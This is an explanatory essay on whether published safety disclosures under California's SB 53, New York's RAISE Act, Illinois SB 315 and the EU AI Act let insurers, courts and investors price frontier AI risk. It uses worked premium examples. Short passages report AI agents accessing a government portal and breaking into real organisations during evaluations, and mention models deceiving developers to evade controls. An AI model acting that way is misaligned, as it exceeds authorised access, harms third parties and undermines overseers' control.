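# How disclosure feeds insurance, liability and investor pricing of AI risk

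## The claim that public information lets markets price AI risk

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they see some of the misuse that follows a release. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest of them to publish part of what they learn. The usual argument for requiring disclosure is that the public and the government ought to know. Some lawyers, policy researchers and insurance specialists add an economic argument. They say that once the information is public, insurers can use it to set premiums, courts can use it to decide who was careless, investors can demand higher returns from risky companies, and customers can switch to another developer. Each response costs a dangerous developer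 money, which gives it a reason to take care without officials having to choose its safeguards.

The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers know things about their models' dangers that outsiders do not.
2. Disclosure, meaning what developers publish about capabilities, safeguards, tests and incidents, by choice or by law, conveys that knowledge accurately.
3. Pricers can turn the information into an estimate of loss. (A pricer is anyone whose decision attaches a cost to a developer's risk: an insurer, a court, an investor or a customer.)
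4. The resulting cost lands on the developer.
5. The cost is large enough to change what the developer does, even for the worst losses.

The conclusion holds only if every step in the argument does. An accurate safety report won't affect premiums if insurers can't translate it into dollars, and even a correct premium has no effect if the developer can decline to buy the policy. Developers' knowledge advantage over outsiders is also weaker than it looks, because having test results and incident logs that nobody else has doesn't mean they know the odds of a disaster.

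### Third-party harm, tort and insurance

The ordinary price of an AI product leaves out the harm it may do to people other than the developer and the customer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written much of the case for AI liability, gives the textbook account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). OpenAI sells a product to a customer, and the customer's use of it may hurt someone else. Economists call such a cost an externality, and lawyers call it third-party harm when the victim has no contract with the developer.

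Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a model that could cause a $100 million loss to companies that never dealt with its developer. The chance of this in any year is 1 in 100 for A's model and 4 in 100 for B's. Multiplying the chance by the size of the loss gives an expected loss of $1 million a year from A's model and $4 million from B's. B could reduce its risk to A's level by spending $2 million a year on better safeguards. This would cut expected losses by $3 million a year, but B would be $2 million a year poorer because it pays for none of the damage.

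Tort liability, the civil-law duty to compensate others for wrongful harm, is one way to make B pay for the harm it causes. In the United States it is mostly state law. Under the negligence standard, a defendant pays if it took less than reasonable care; under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how American scholars and judges in the mid-twentieth century extended strict liability to products and made negligence easier to prove, so that corporations would bear the costs they imposed on others. If B faces strict liability and has the money to pay, its expected bill is $4 million a year, and spending $2 million on safeguards reduces that bill by $3 million. Ball is sceptical of how well this works in practice, because very few cases reach trial, courts have awarded very different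 sums for similar harms, and victims receive only about half of the money awarded. The uneven awards are the more serious problem for deterrence, because they make it hard for a defendant to predict what it will owe, whereas it pays the full award whatever share the lawyers keep.

Insurance spreads such bills across many payers. A hundred firms like A can expect about one $100 million loss a year between them, so each can pay roughly $1 million into a pool instead of facing a $100 million bill alone. An insurer's price, the premium, covers that expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of the capital it must hold against a bad year. This arithmetic assumes that losses mostly arrive one at a time. Insurance also gives a firm less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers respond by inspecting their customers and charging careless ones more. Cristian Trout,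 a policy researcher, gathered cases for *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) in which insurers did and did not reduce harm. He concludes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that insurance can reduce harm on balance where the insured firm had too little reason to be careful to begin with.

### What each pricer does

An insurer has to set B's premium before anything has gone wrong. If it has equal numbers of customers like A and like B and cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average, $2.5 million before expenses. B then has no reason to buy $2 million of safeguards, because it gets no discount for them. A pays more than double its expected loss and may prefer to go without cover. An insurer that can tell them apart charges A $1 million and B $4 million, and the $3 million difference gives B an incentive to improve.

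Courts price AI risk after harm occurs, by awarding damages. Beforehand, the developer faces an expected cost equal to the chance of a judgment multiplied by the likely award. Published test results and safety commitments can serve as evidence of what the developer knew and how much care it claimed to take. They may also help a court decide whether the model caused the harm at all. Reddy, in a short essay on lessons from nuclear insurance, argues that courts will probably need transparency rules to reconstruct the chain of events when a model's output contributes to a disaster through several intermediate steps.

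Investors price risk through what they will pay for a stake in the company. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the risk-adjusted value of an investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) the standard deviation of possible returns and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose investors expect $500 million from B with a standard deviation of $400 million, and λ is 0.5. They value the investment at $300 million. If news of B's poor safety record widens the standard deviation to $600 million, the value drops to $200 million. But E(X) is a private return, so harm to outsiders enters the sum only if it comes back to the company as damages, fines or lost business. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also let λ vary with how much investors are missing, and allow the effect to run either way: the uninformed may be too timid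 or too bold. On that model, disclosure could make capital cheaper for a developer as easily as dearer.

Customers who learn that a product is risky can pay less, insist on better contract terms or switch to a rival. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, explains why this protects people from bad consumer goods better than from bad AI. The people who buy a consumer product are usually the people it might injure, while much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it. Weil argues that this overlap between buyers and potential victims is why product testing by Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, works despite the apparent conflict of interest in manufacturers now paying for the tests.

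Insurers, investors and customers will therefore price harm to outsiders mainly to the extent that they expect the developer to have to pay for it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that a company that expects no liability for a harm has no reason to buy insurance against it. They compare AI risk to climate change. The science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that knowledge alone came nowhere near aligning fossil fuel companies' incentives with the public's, because emitting carbon stayed cheap. They see liability as serving the same purpose for AI that a carbon price would serve for emissions.

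### Who makes the claim

Moreira Tomei and colleagues make the fullest case that public information lets markets price AI risk. One of them, Rupal Jain, is affiliated with the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence all depend on disclosure, because each needs reliable data about AI systems. If companies disclosed this data in a standard format, non-specialists could compare them, and the paper expects that safer companies would then attract capital and win contracts, and that rivals would copy them. It does not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Its case study for insurance is commercial property in disaster-prone areas, where owners installed new roofs to hold down rising premiums. This shows a price changing behaviour, but the owners were protecting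 their own buildings, so it leaves open whether premiums work as well when the harm falls on others.

Weil argues that pricing could also encourage disclosure. Insurers charge more when they cannot judge how dangerous a system is, and he expects this surcharge to act as "a tax on opacity and misalignment". A developer could lower its premium by opening itself to inspection, even if no law required it to. The idea depends on his proposal that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance, and he accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme catastrophes. A year earlier, he and Arnold dismissed a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance, and an insurer setting a premium has the same problem. Weil replies that the insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, set high where there is little evidence.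 That may be enough for insurers to write policies, but it is less clear that prices raised to cover uncertainty would distinguish one developer's risk from another's.

Trout's version starts from a failure in cyber insurance. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit, but nobody learned how to prevent the next breach. Trout concludes that policymakers should require transparency and assign liability more clearly, so that insurers profit more from reducing harm than from hiding it.

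An earlier opinion piece by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, relies less on public disclosure. It argues that insurers profit from pricing risk accurately, and that AI vendors that need cover to win contracts must adopt whatever safeguards the insurers demand. In that account, insurers get most of their information from audits and risk modelling, and none of it has to be public. An insurer can ask for test results in confidence, as can a large investor before a deal, and a plaintiff's lawyer can seek them once a suit is under way. Public disclosure adds most for ordinary customers, small shareholders, and victims who do not yet know whom to sue, because they lack such access.

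All three have worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that develops standards, audits and risk models it hopes insurers will use. Kvist is its chief executive and Dattani a co-founder. Trout was a consultant to the company when the piece appeared and later became a research fellow there. He states that he completed his own study before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. Some of the people most confident that insurers can model AI risk are therefore in the business of supplying those models, though this does not refute their arguments.

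The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is concerned that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the information gap between insurers and their customers as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, and argues that closing it would make all the others easier to fix. The paper's proposals include a federal database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to verify companies' claims about their controls. Most of its evidence concerns firms that use AI, whose insurers may not even know which model they run. That gap is more basic than not knowing how dangerous a named developer's model is, and a database would fill it more easily.

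### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which sought to impose liability on companies whose models caused serious harm, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Technology companies fought the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he also commissioned an expert report on how to regulate frontier AI. A draft circulating by April 2025 favoured transparency and contained little about liability. Weil and Arnold commented on the draft in a personal capacity, and the Institute for Law & AI published their comments. They asked the working group to acknowledge that transparency makes liability and private contracts work better, because parties who know the risks can agree more efficiently on who will bear them.

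SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In an interview quoted in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 "more of a liability-focused bill" and its successor "more focused on transparency". SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Any serious financial pressure on developers from SB 53 would have to come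 mostly from insurers, courts, investors and customers.

After California chose disclosure over liability, commentators disagreed about whether disclosure could serve the same purpose. Schwarcz and Wolff think California chose well. They expect liability insurers to struggle to model AI risks or make their clients safer, but say mandatory reports would build up the data insurers lack. They therefore accept that disclosure helps pricing, but doubt that pricing will do much for safety. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favors SB 53 for the information it gives the state, and its argument does not rely on insurers or courts.

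Under Ball's plan, a developer that meets the standards of a licensed private body is protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, much as a telephone company is not liable for fraud committed by phone. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the reasoning behind such bargains, which is that companies with immunity can, in principle, be fully open about their practices. The same reasoning counts against the claim that public information lets markets price AI risk, since a company that expects its publications to be used against it in court has a reason to publish less. Weil and Arnold reply that granting protection in return for duties as light as reporting and outside verification would greatly weaken a developer's reason to take any precaution the rules do not specify.

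## What developers disclose and whether it can be used to estimate losses

To charge one developer four times as much as another, an insurer needs evidence that the first developer's model is four times as likely to cause a loss. Developers hold most of that evidence. How useful the published part is to an outsider depends on which kinds of evidence it contains, whether anyone has checked it, and how late it is published.

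### Four kinds of information

Developers can disclose what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how widely and where people use it, and what has already gone wrong. A loss estimate needs all four, because expected loss is frequency times severity and a test of a model's abilities measures neither. For deliberate misuse, a simple version of the sum is

expected yearly loss = N × s × c × L

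where N is the number of serious attempts at misuse in a year, s the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, c the share of those in which the model is capable enough to finish the job, and L the damage from each success. Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on each developer's model, each model can finish one in ten of the attacks it agrees to help with, and each success costs $100 million. A's safeguards let through 1 attempt in 200, which gives 20 × 0.005 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $1 million a year. B's safeguards let through 1 in 50, which gives $4 million. The two models could have identical scores on every capability test, since c is the same for both.

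Expected loss can depend as much on usage as on safeguards. If A's model became popular enough to attract 80 attempts a year, its expected loss would rise to B's $4 million without any change to the model. L also depends on where people use the model, since the same fault does more damage in a hospital network than in a homework app.

Every number in the calculation is an estimate, and the result can be checked only against past incidents. For rare losses, that takes a long time. The chance of going ten years without a $100 million loss is about two in three for B and about nine in ten for A, so a decade without one would do little to distinguish them. Near misses, meaning incidents that did little harm but could have led to far worse, are more common. In the example, about four attempts would get past B's safeguards in ten years, and about one would get past A's.

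Schwarcz and Wolff recount that most early cyber insurance policies covered little except data breaches because state laws made companies report breaches of personal data, but not ransomware or espionage. This is good evidence that compulsory reporting can help make a kind of loss insurable. But even a decent record can go out of date quickly. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims jumped without warning, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff also point out that a hacking victim may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, in which case no reporting rule will capture the model's part in the loss.

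### What the laws make public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to officials. Each developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model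 commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

For a pricer, these documents are most informative about c and somewhat informative about s. The act doesn't require a developer to publish how many people use a model, in which industries, or how often its safeguards fail. The closest required disclosure is a statement of the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

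Developers report what has gone wrong mostly to officials. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but insurers aren't on that list. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. An insurer might learn from it how many incidents the industry had,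 which could help it set an average premium, but it could not tell which developers had them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion then applies. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A $100 million loss at B would ordinarily fall outside the definition, as would most of the near misses that could have warned of it. The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

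New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows California closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. These reports are again exempt from public disclosure, and the first anonymised yearly report is due in 2028. Incident reports go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers. The act lets the office share reports with other government bodies but does not direct it to share them with insurers. The office has broad power to make rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that it may add reporting or publication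 requirements. It could presumably ask for usage figures or safeguard failure rates without a new law.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and draws much of its text from the other two acts. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), summaries of risk from internal use go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports go to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also have a yearly audit by an independent third party.

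The European Union's AI Act relies more on a regulator and on business customers. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not if they carry systemic risk. Providers must give technical documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The act also takes some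 account of usage, because one criterion for designating a model as a systemic risk is whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

| Item | Recipient | Use to a pricer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Public | Shows which safeguards the developer has promised, though not how well they work |
| Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments (same three states) | Public | Evidence of capability, some evidence on safeguards, no frequency of loss |
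| Critical safety incident reports (same three states) | State officials | The best evidence of frequency, but California and New York release only anonymised, aggregated information |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (same three states) | State officials | None unless the developer shares them |
| Documentation for companies building on a model (EU) | Those companies | Helps business customers, and perhaps their insurers, judge capabilities and limits |
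| Technical documentation and serious incident reports (EU) | AI Office and national authorities | None unless officials or the developer publish them |
| Summary of training data (EU) | Public | Little for estimating catastrophic losses |

Insurers can privately ask a developer for the missing items, but people without that access have little information beyond the table's public rows.

### Benchmarks and restricted models

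Developers publish most about capability, usually as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In a June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for their own losses), examined whether such scores help insurers. Pocock argues in the report that insurers need to know how models behave in practice and that current benchmarking must change a great deal to provide that information.

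Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the report's complaints about benchmarks. A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions in ways that get its user sued. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. Many leading models now score close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95 percent on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98 percent on a programming test. If two models both score 95 percent, an insurer cannot use the score to justify different premiums. No benchmark can cover the practically endless range of things people will type into a deployed model.

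Benchmarks also test one model at a time, so they don't measure the risk that many of an insurer's customers will fail together because they rely on the same model. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, gives the example of a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. To anticipate such a loss, an insurer would need usage information showing which of its customers depend on which model.

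Gallagher Re instead wants measures closer to s and to the frequency of ordinary failures. It asks for tests with realistic and hostile inputs, repeated as models change, which would show how often a model makes things up and how stable its decisions are (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Running one broad index of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, and although a test built for underwriting would surely cost more, premiums in the running example are in the millions. Gallagher Re has a commercial interest here, since it has called AI liability insurance the next big area of growth and brokers earn money when insurers sell more cover. But anyone can check its point about scores near the ceiling, and a broker hoping to sell cover has little reason to exaggerate how hard the risk is to price.

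The other half of the report concerns access. On 7 April 2026, as Insurance Times reported, Anthropic announced that it would not release its most powerful model, Claude Mythos, to the general public because the model was too good at exploiting software weaknesses. It gave access to vetted partners instead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re argues that insurers need wider independent testing. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said. Like Weil, he expects insurers to charge extra for risks they cannot assess.

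Part of this was out of date almost immediately. On 9 June, the day before Risk & Insurance covered the report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same tier with added guardrails, to the general public (Goldman, 2026). The institute had also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available, performed about as well as Mythos on the same cyber tests. An insurer can therefore learn a good deal about AI-assisted hacking in general from models that anyone can test. Pricing Anthropic's risk in particular is harder, because testing Fable 5 shows how the guarded model behaves but not what someone could do with the version that lacks the guardrails. Goldman also reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy a day after the release. An outsider who tested that ability before the reversal could have recorded a low score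 without knowing why.

### What an underwriter could take from a system card

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release, and it can also serve as the developer's transparency report under SB 53. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

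An underwriter, the person at an insurer who decides whether and at what price to accept a risk, could use these statements to decide what to look into. They suggest giving the unguarded model more attention than a weaker one and asking how many people have access to it and who they are. But neither statement can go into the sum. To get N, the underwriter would need to know how many well-resourced groups want to do such harm and would try to use this model. The word "significantly" doesn't give a value for c. A finding that a model is under a threshold doesn't show how far under it is, and the damage from an attack depends on targets that have nothing to do with the model.

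The most useful figure in a system card would be the rate at which attacks get past the safeguards, but it can understate the risk. If safeguards block 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real attackers may also choose better attacks than the testers did. The rate is more reliable for comparing models. If a developer runs the same attacks on two successive models and the second lets through half as many, an insurer has some reason to think that s has fallen, even without knowing its true level.

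The US government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. The government claimed to have found a way around some of them and restricted the model, while Anthropic maintained that the flaw was not serious enough to justify this, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this reversal as part of a volatile approach to controlling frontier AI. An insurer asked to quote a premium that month would have had no way to tell which of these two well-informed parties was right about s.

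### Verification

Verification means that someone other than the developer checks a claim against the underlying evidence and is free to report that it is false. Without it, a safety claim changes an estimate very little, because a dangerous developer would make the same claim. Suppose an insurer thinks a new customer is equally likely to be like A or like B, which makes the fair premium $2.5 million before expenses. Developers like A always describe their safeguards as strong, and developers like B do so 90 percent of the time. After hearing the claim, the insurer raises its estimate of the chance that the customer is like A from 50 to about 53 percent, and the premium falls only to $2.42 million. Suppose instead that the insurer relies on an auditor who passes 95 percent of developers like A and 20 percent of developers like B. A pass raises the estimate from 50 to 83 percent and lowers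 the premium to about $1.5 million.

Penalties for lying could make an unaudited claim more believable. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, while B would save $3 million a year by passing as A. New York allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which would cancel one year's saving if the state caught every violation. If these were the only penalties, B could still profit from a false claim, but other laws against fraud also apply.

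California requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report the extent of their involvement, but sets no minimum. Earlier drafts of New York's law required third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's audit requirement is therefore the main legal advance on this point, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider move away from relying on developers' self-reporting.

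However, the audit checks compliance. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the developer hires an independent third party to check each year that it has complied with the act. B could therefore pass by complying fully with a weak framework. Kierans and colleagues cite, as a warning, research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance procedures had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of awkward safety problems. They still favour third-party checks, and point to aviation, where detailed documentation lets authorities trace and audit safety-critical software.

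An auditor who tested the safeguards directly would be more useful to an insurer than one who checked whether a company followed its own rules. New York may get similar testing from a new centre at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre has $55 million in backing and a mandate to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Whether it helps with pricing AI risk will depend on how much access developers give it and how much it publishes.

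### When silence counts as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to think that none of these laws should be necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers who know how good their product is and can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check their claims. For example, developer A might have an expected loss of $1 million and developer B one of $4 million. If both stay silent, the insurer charges each the average, $2.5 million. A can prove that its expected loss is lower, so it publishes and pays less. The insurer then infers that a silent developer must be like B and charges it $4 million, so B gains nothing from silence. With many developers, the safest publish first, which raises the average risk of those still silent, and the safest of the remainder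 publish next. This continues until insurers assume that any developer still silent has the highest possible risk.

For frontier AI, the argument fails for several reasons. The most obvious is that disclosures are not verified, so B can publish the same claims as A. The theory also assumes that everyone knows the seller has the information. Suppose there are eight developers, four like A and four like B, and half of each type have never tested how often their safeguards fail. The two like A that have run the test publish their good results. The other six, four of them like B, stay silent. The average expected loss among these six is $3 million, so a developer like B with bad results can pass as untested and save $1 million a year.

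Publishing can also cost a developer money, because it may reveal trade secrets, show attackers where a safeguard is weak or give evidence to people who later sue. If it costs A more than the $1.5 million it would save by separating itself from B, both can stay silent and the insurer learns nothing. Developers may also have good reasons to withhold information, some of which SB 53's redaction rule recognises, so a redacted page is weaker evidence of danger than the theory implies. The pressure to publish exists only if someone sets a price that depends on what developers disclose, and a developer that buys no insurance has no premium to reduce.

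Disclosure laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and results give outsiders better grounds for suspicion when a report contains no results. The same laws may make public silence about incidents harder to interpret, because developers report incidents to officials in confidence. A developer that discloses no incidents publicly may have had none, or it may have reported them only to the state.

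### How late the news comes

Accurate information cannot affect a premium that the insurer has already agreed. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, reached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in incidents going back to April. An insurer renewing either company's policy on 1 July would have set the price without knowing about these incidents.

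For about two months in the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It then took between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. The first delay is a problem for the premise that developers know more than outsiders, because a disclosure rule can't make developers report what they don't know. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it would have covered only the second delay. It may not have applied at all, because neither company's incidents are known to have injured anyone. Unless a model deceived its own developer in the way the act describes, they probably weren't critical safety incidents under SB 53.

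A lag of three or four months is tolerable for pricing, because insurers mostly reprice once a year and could use the information at the next renewal. Both disclosures also named the developer, which the states' anonymised reports will not do. Delay matters more to an insurer that wants to warn its other customers. Gallagher Re cites data showing that attackers in 2026 take about ten hours on average to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure, compared with more than two years in 2018. Even New York's 72-hour deadline is slow by that standard, and reports made under it go to officials rather than insurers.

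The incidents are also hard to convert into a rate. Three organisations were breached, but an underwriter would also need to know how many evaluations Anthropic ran over the same months and how many of those gave a model a route to the open internet. Three breaches in a thousand such runs would suggest a much riskier developer than three in a million.

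## How an insurer turns information into a premium

An insurer that knew how often a developer's models broke into other companies' systems would still have to turn that rate into a price. In its simplest form the price is

premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for risk and capital

Expenses are mostly salaries, brokers' commissions and the cost of handling claims. The charge for risk and capital pays the investors whose money backs the policy. The insurer needs that money because a large claim may arrive long before the insurer has collected enough in premiums to pay it.

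Now suppose that A and B could each cause a $1 billion loss to outsiders and would be legally liable for it. If the yearly chance of that loss is 0.2 percent at A and 2 percent at B, the expected yearly losses, leaving expenses aside, are $2 million and $20 million.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed premium formula for AI agents. AIUC led the report, and its many co-authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The formula multiplies severity, probability and amount of use by adjustments for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses together. It then divides the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin, so a cost of $9 million and a margin of 10 percent give a premium of $10 million. Because the terms are multiplied, an insurer that puts the probability ten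 times too low also sets the premium ten times too low.

### Pricing with and without past claims

For familiar risks such as car accidents, insurers estimate the probability by counting past claims. An insurer that sees N claims in T years of cover estimates the annual rate as N/T. If claims arrive independently at a steady true rate λ, the variance of that estimate is λ/T. After ten years of insuring B, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the 2 percent rate the insurer is trying to measure. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take 800 years of cover. An insurer with 800 motorists accumulates that much in one year, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to insure.

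Claims records also go out of date. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone is doubling about every four months, so old claims involve models that few people still use. AIUC found that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. An insurer that looked only at frequency would have cut its prices while potential claims grew larger. AIUC itself considers the incident data too noisy for strong conclusions.

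It proposes using test results in place of past claims. Performance evaluations simulate ordinary use and estimate how often a system fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, suggests how bad a failure could be. This could work well for a customer-service agent that sometimes promises the wrong refund, since ten thousand simulated conversations would produce plenty of failures to count. It works much less well for a $1 billion loss. If B's model handles a billion conversations a year, a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster is one disaster in 50 billion conversations, which is too many to simulate. Red teamers can test dangerous requests directly, but the insurer then has to guess how often real attackers will make them.

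Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well with very little data. According to Trout and colleagues, early nuclear insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of one in 20,000. But A and B differ by only a factor of ten, so an estimate accurate to an order of magnitude could set a reasonable average price for frontier developers and still fail to show which of them is dangerous.

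### When the insurer cannot tell A from B

An insurer that covers both developers and cannot tell them apart must again charge each the average, now $11 million, which is $9 million more than A's expected loss. If A decides the cover isn't worth that price and leaves, the insurer has only B, whose expected loss is $20 million, and must raise the price to that level. This process, called adverse selection, can take several rounds when there are more than two developers, because the safest leave first and each departure raises the average risk of those who remain.

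Developers can differ this much on some risks. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in age and ability, but the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. However, copyright leaks are easy to provoke and count, and nobody has a comparable measurement for billion-dollar losses.

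Adverse selection also depends on what the developers believe about their own risk. A leaves only if it knows it is safer than average. Otherwise it stays, and its premium subsidises B. If B wrongly thinks it is as safe as A, both may refuse to pay $11 million, and the insurer sells nothing. More information could help in each case, but an overconfident B would also have to believe it.

Once an insurer can use published evidence to tell the two apart, it charges A $2 million a year and B $20 million. B can then save $18 million a year by becoming as safe as A.

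### The cost of capital

The $22 million a year that the insurer collects from A and B would cover only about 2 percent of a $1 billion claim. If the insurer sets aside the full $1 billion for each policy, and the investors who provide the money want an extra 5 percent a year for putting it at risk, each premium rises by $50 million, to $52 million for A and $70 million for B.

B still saves $18 million by matching A, so the incentive in dollars hasn't changed. But A's premium is now only 26 percent below B's, although B's risk is ten times as high. Discounts in other markets are roughly this size. Trout and colleagues report differences of up to about 40 percent in nuclear insurance, based on engineers' safety reports, and discounts of up to 25 percent in cyber insurance.

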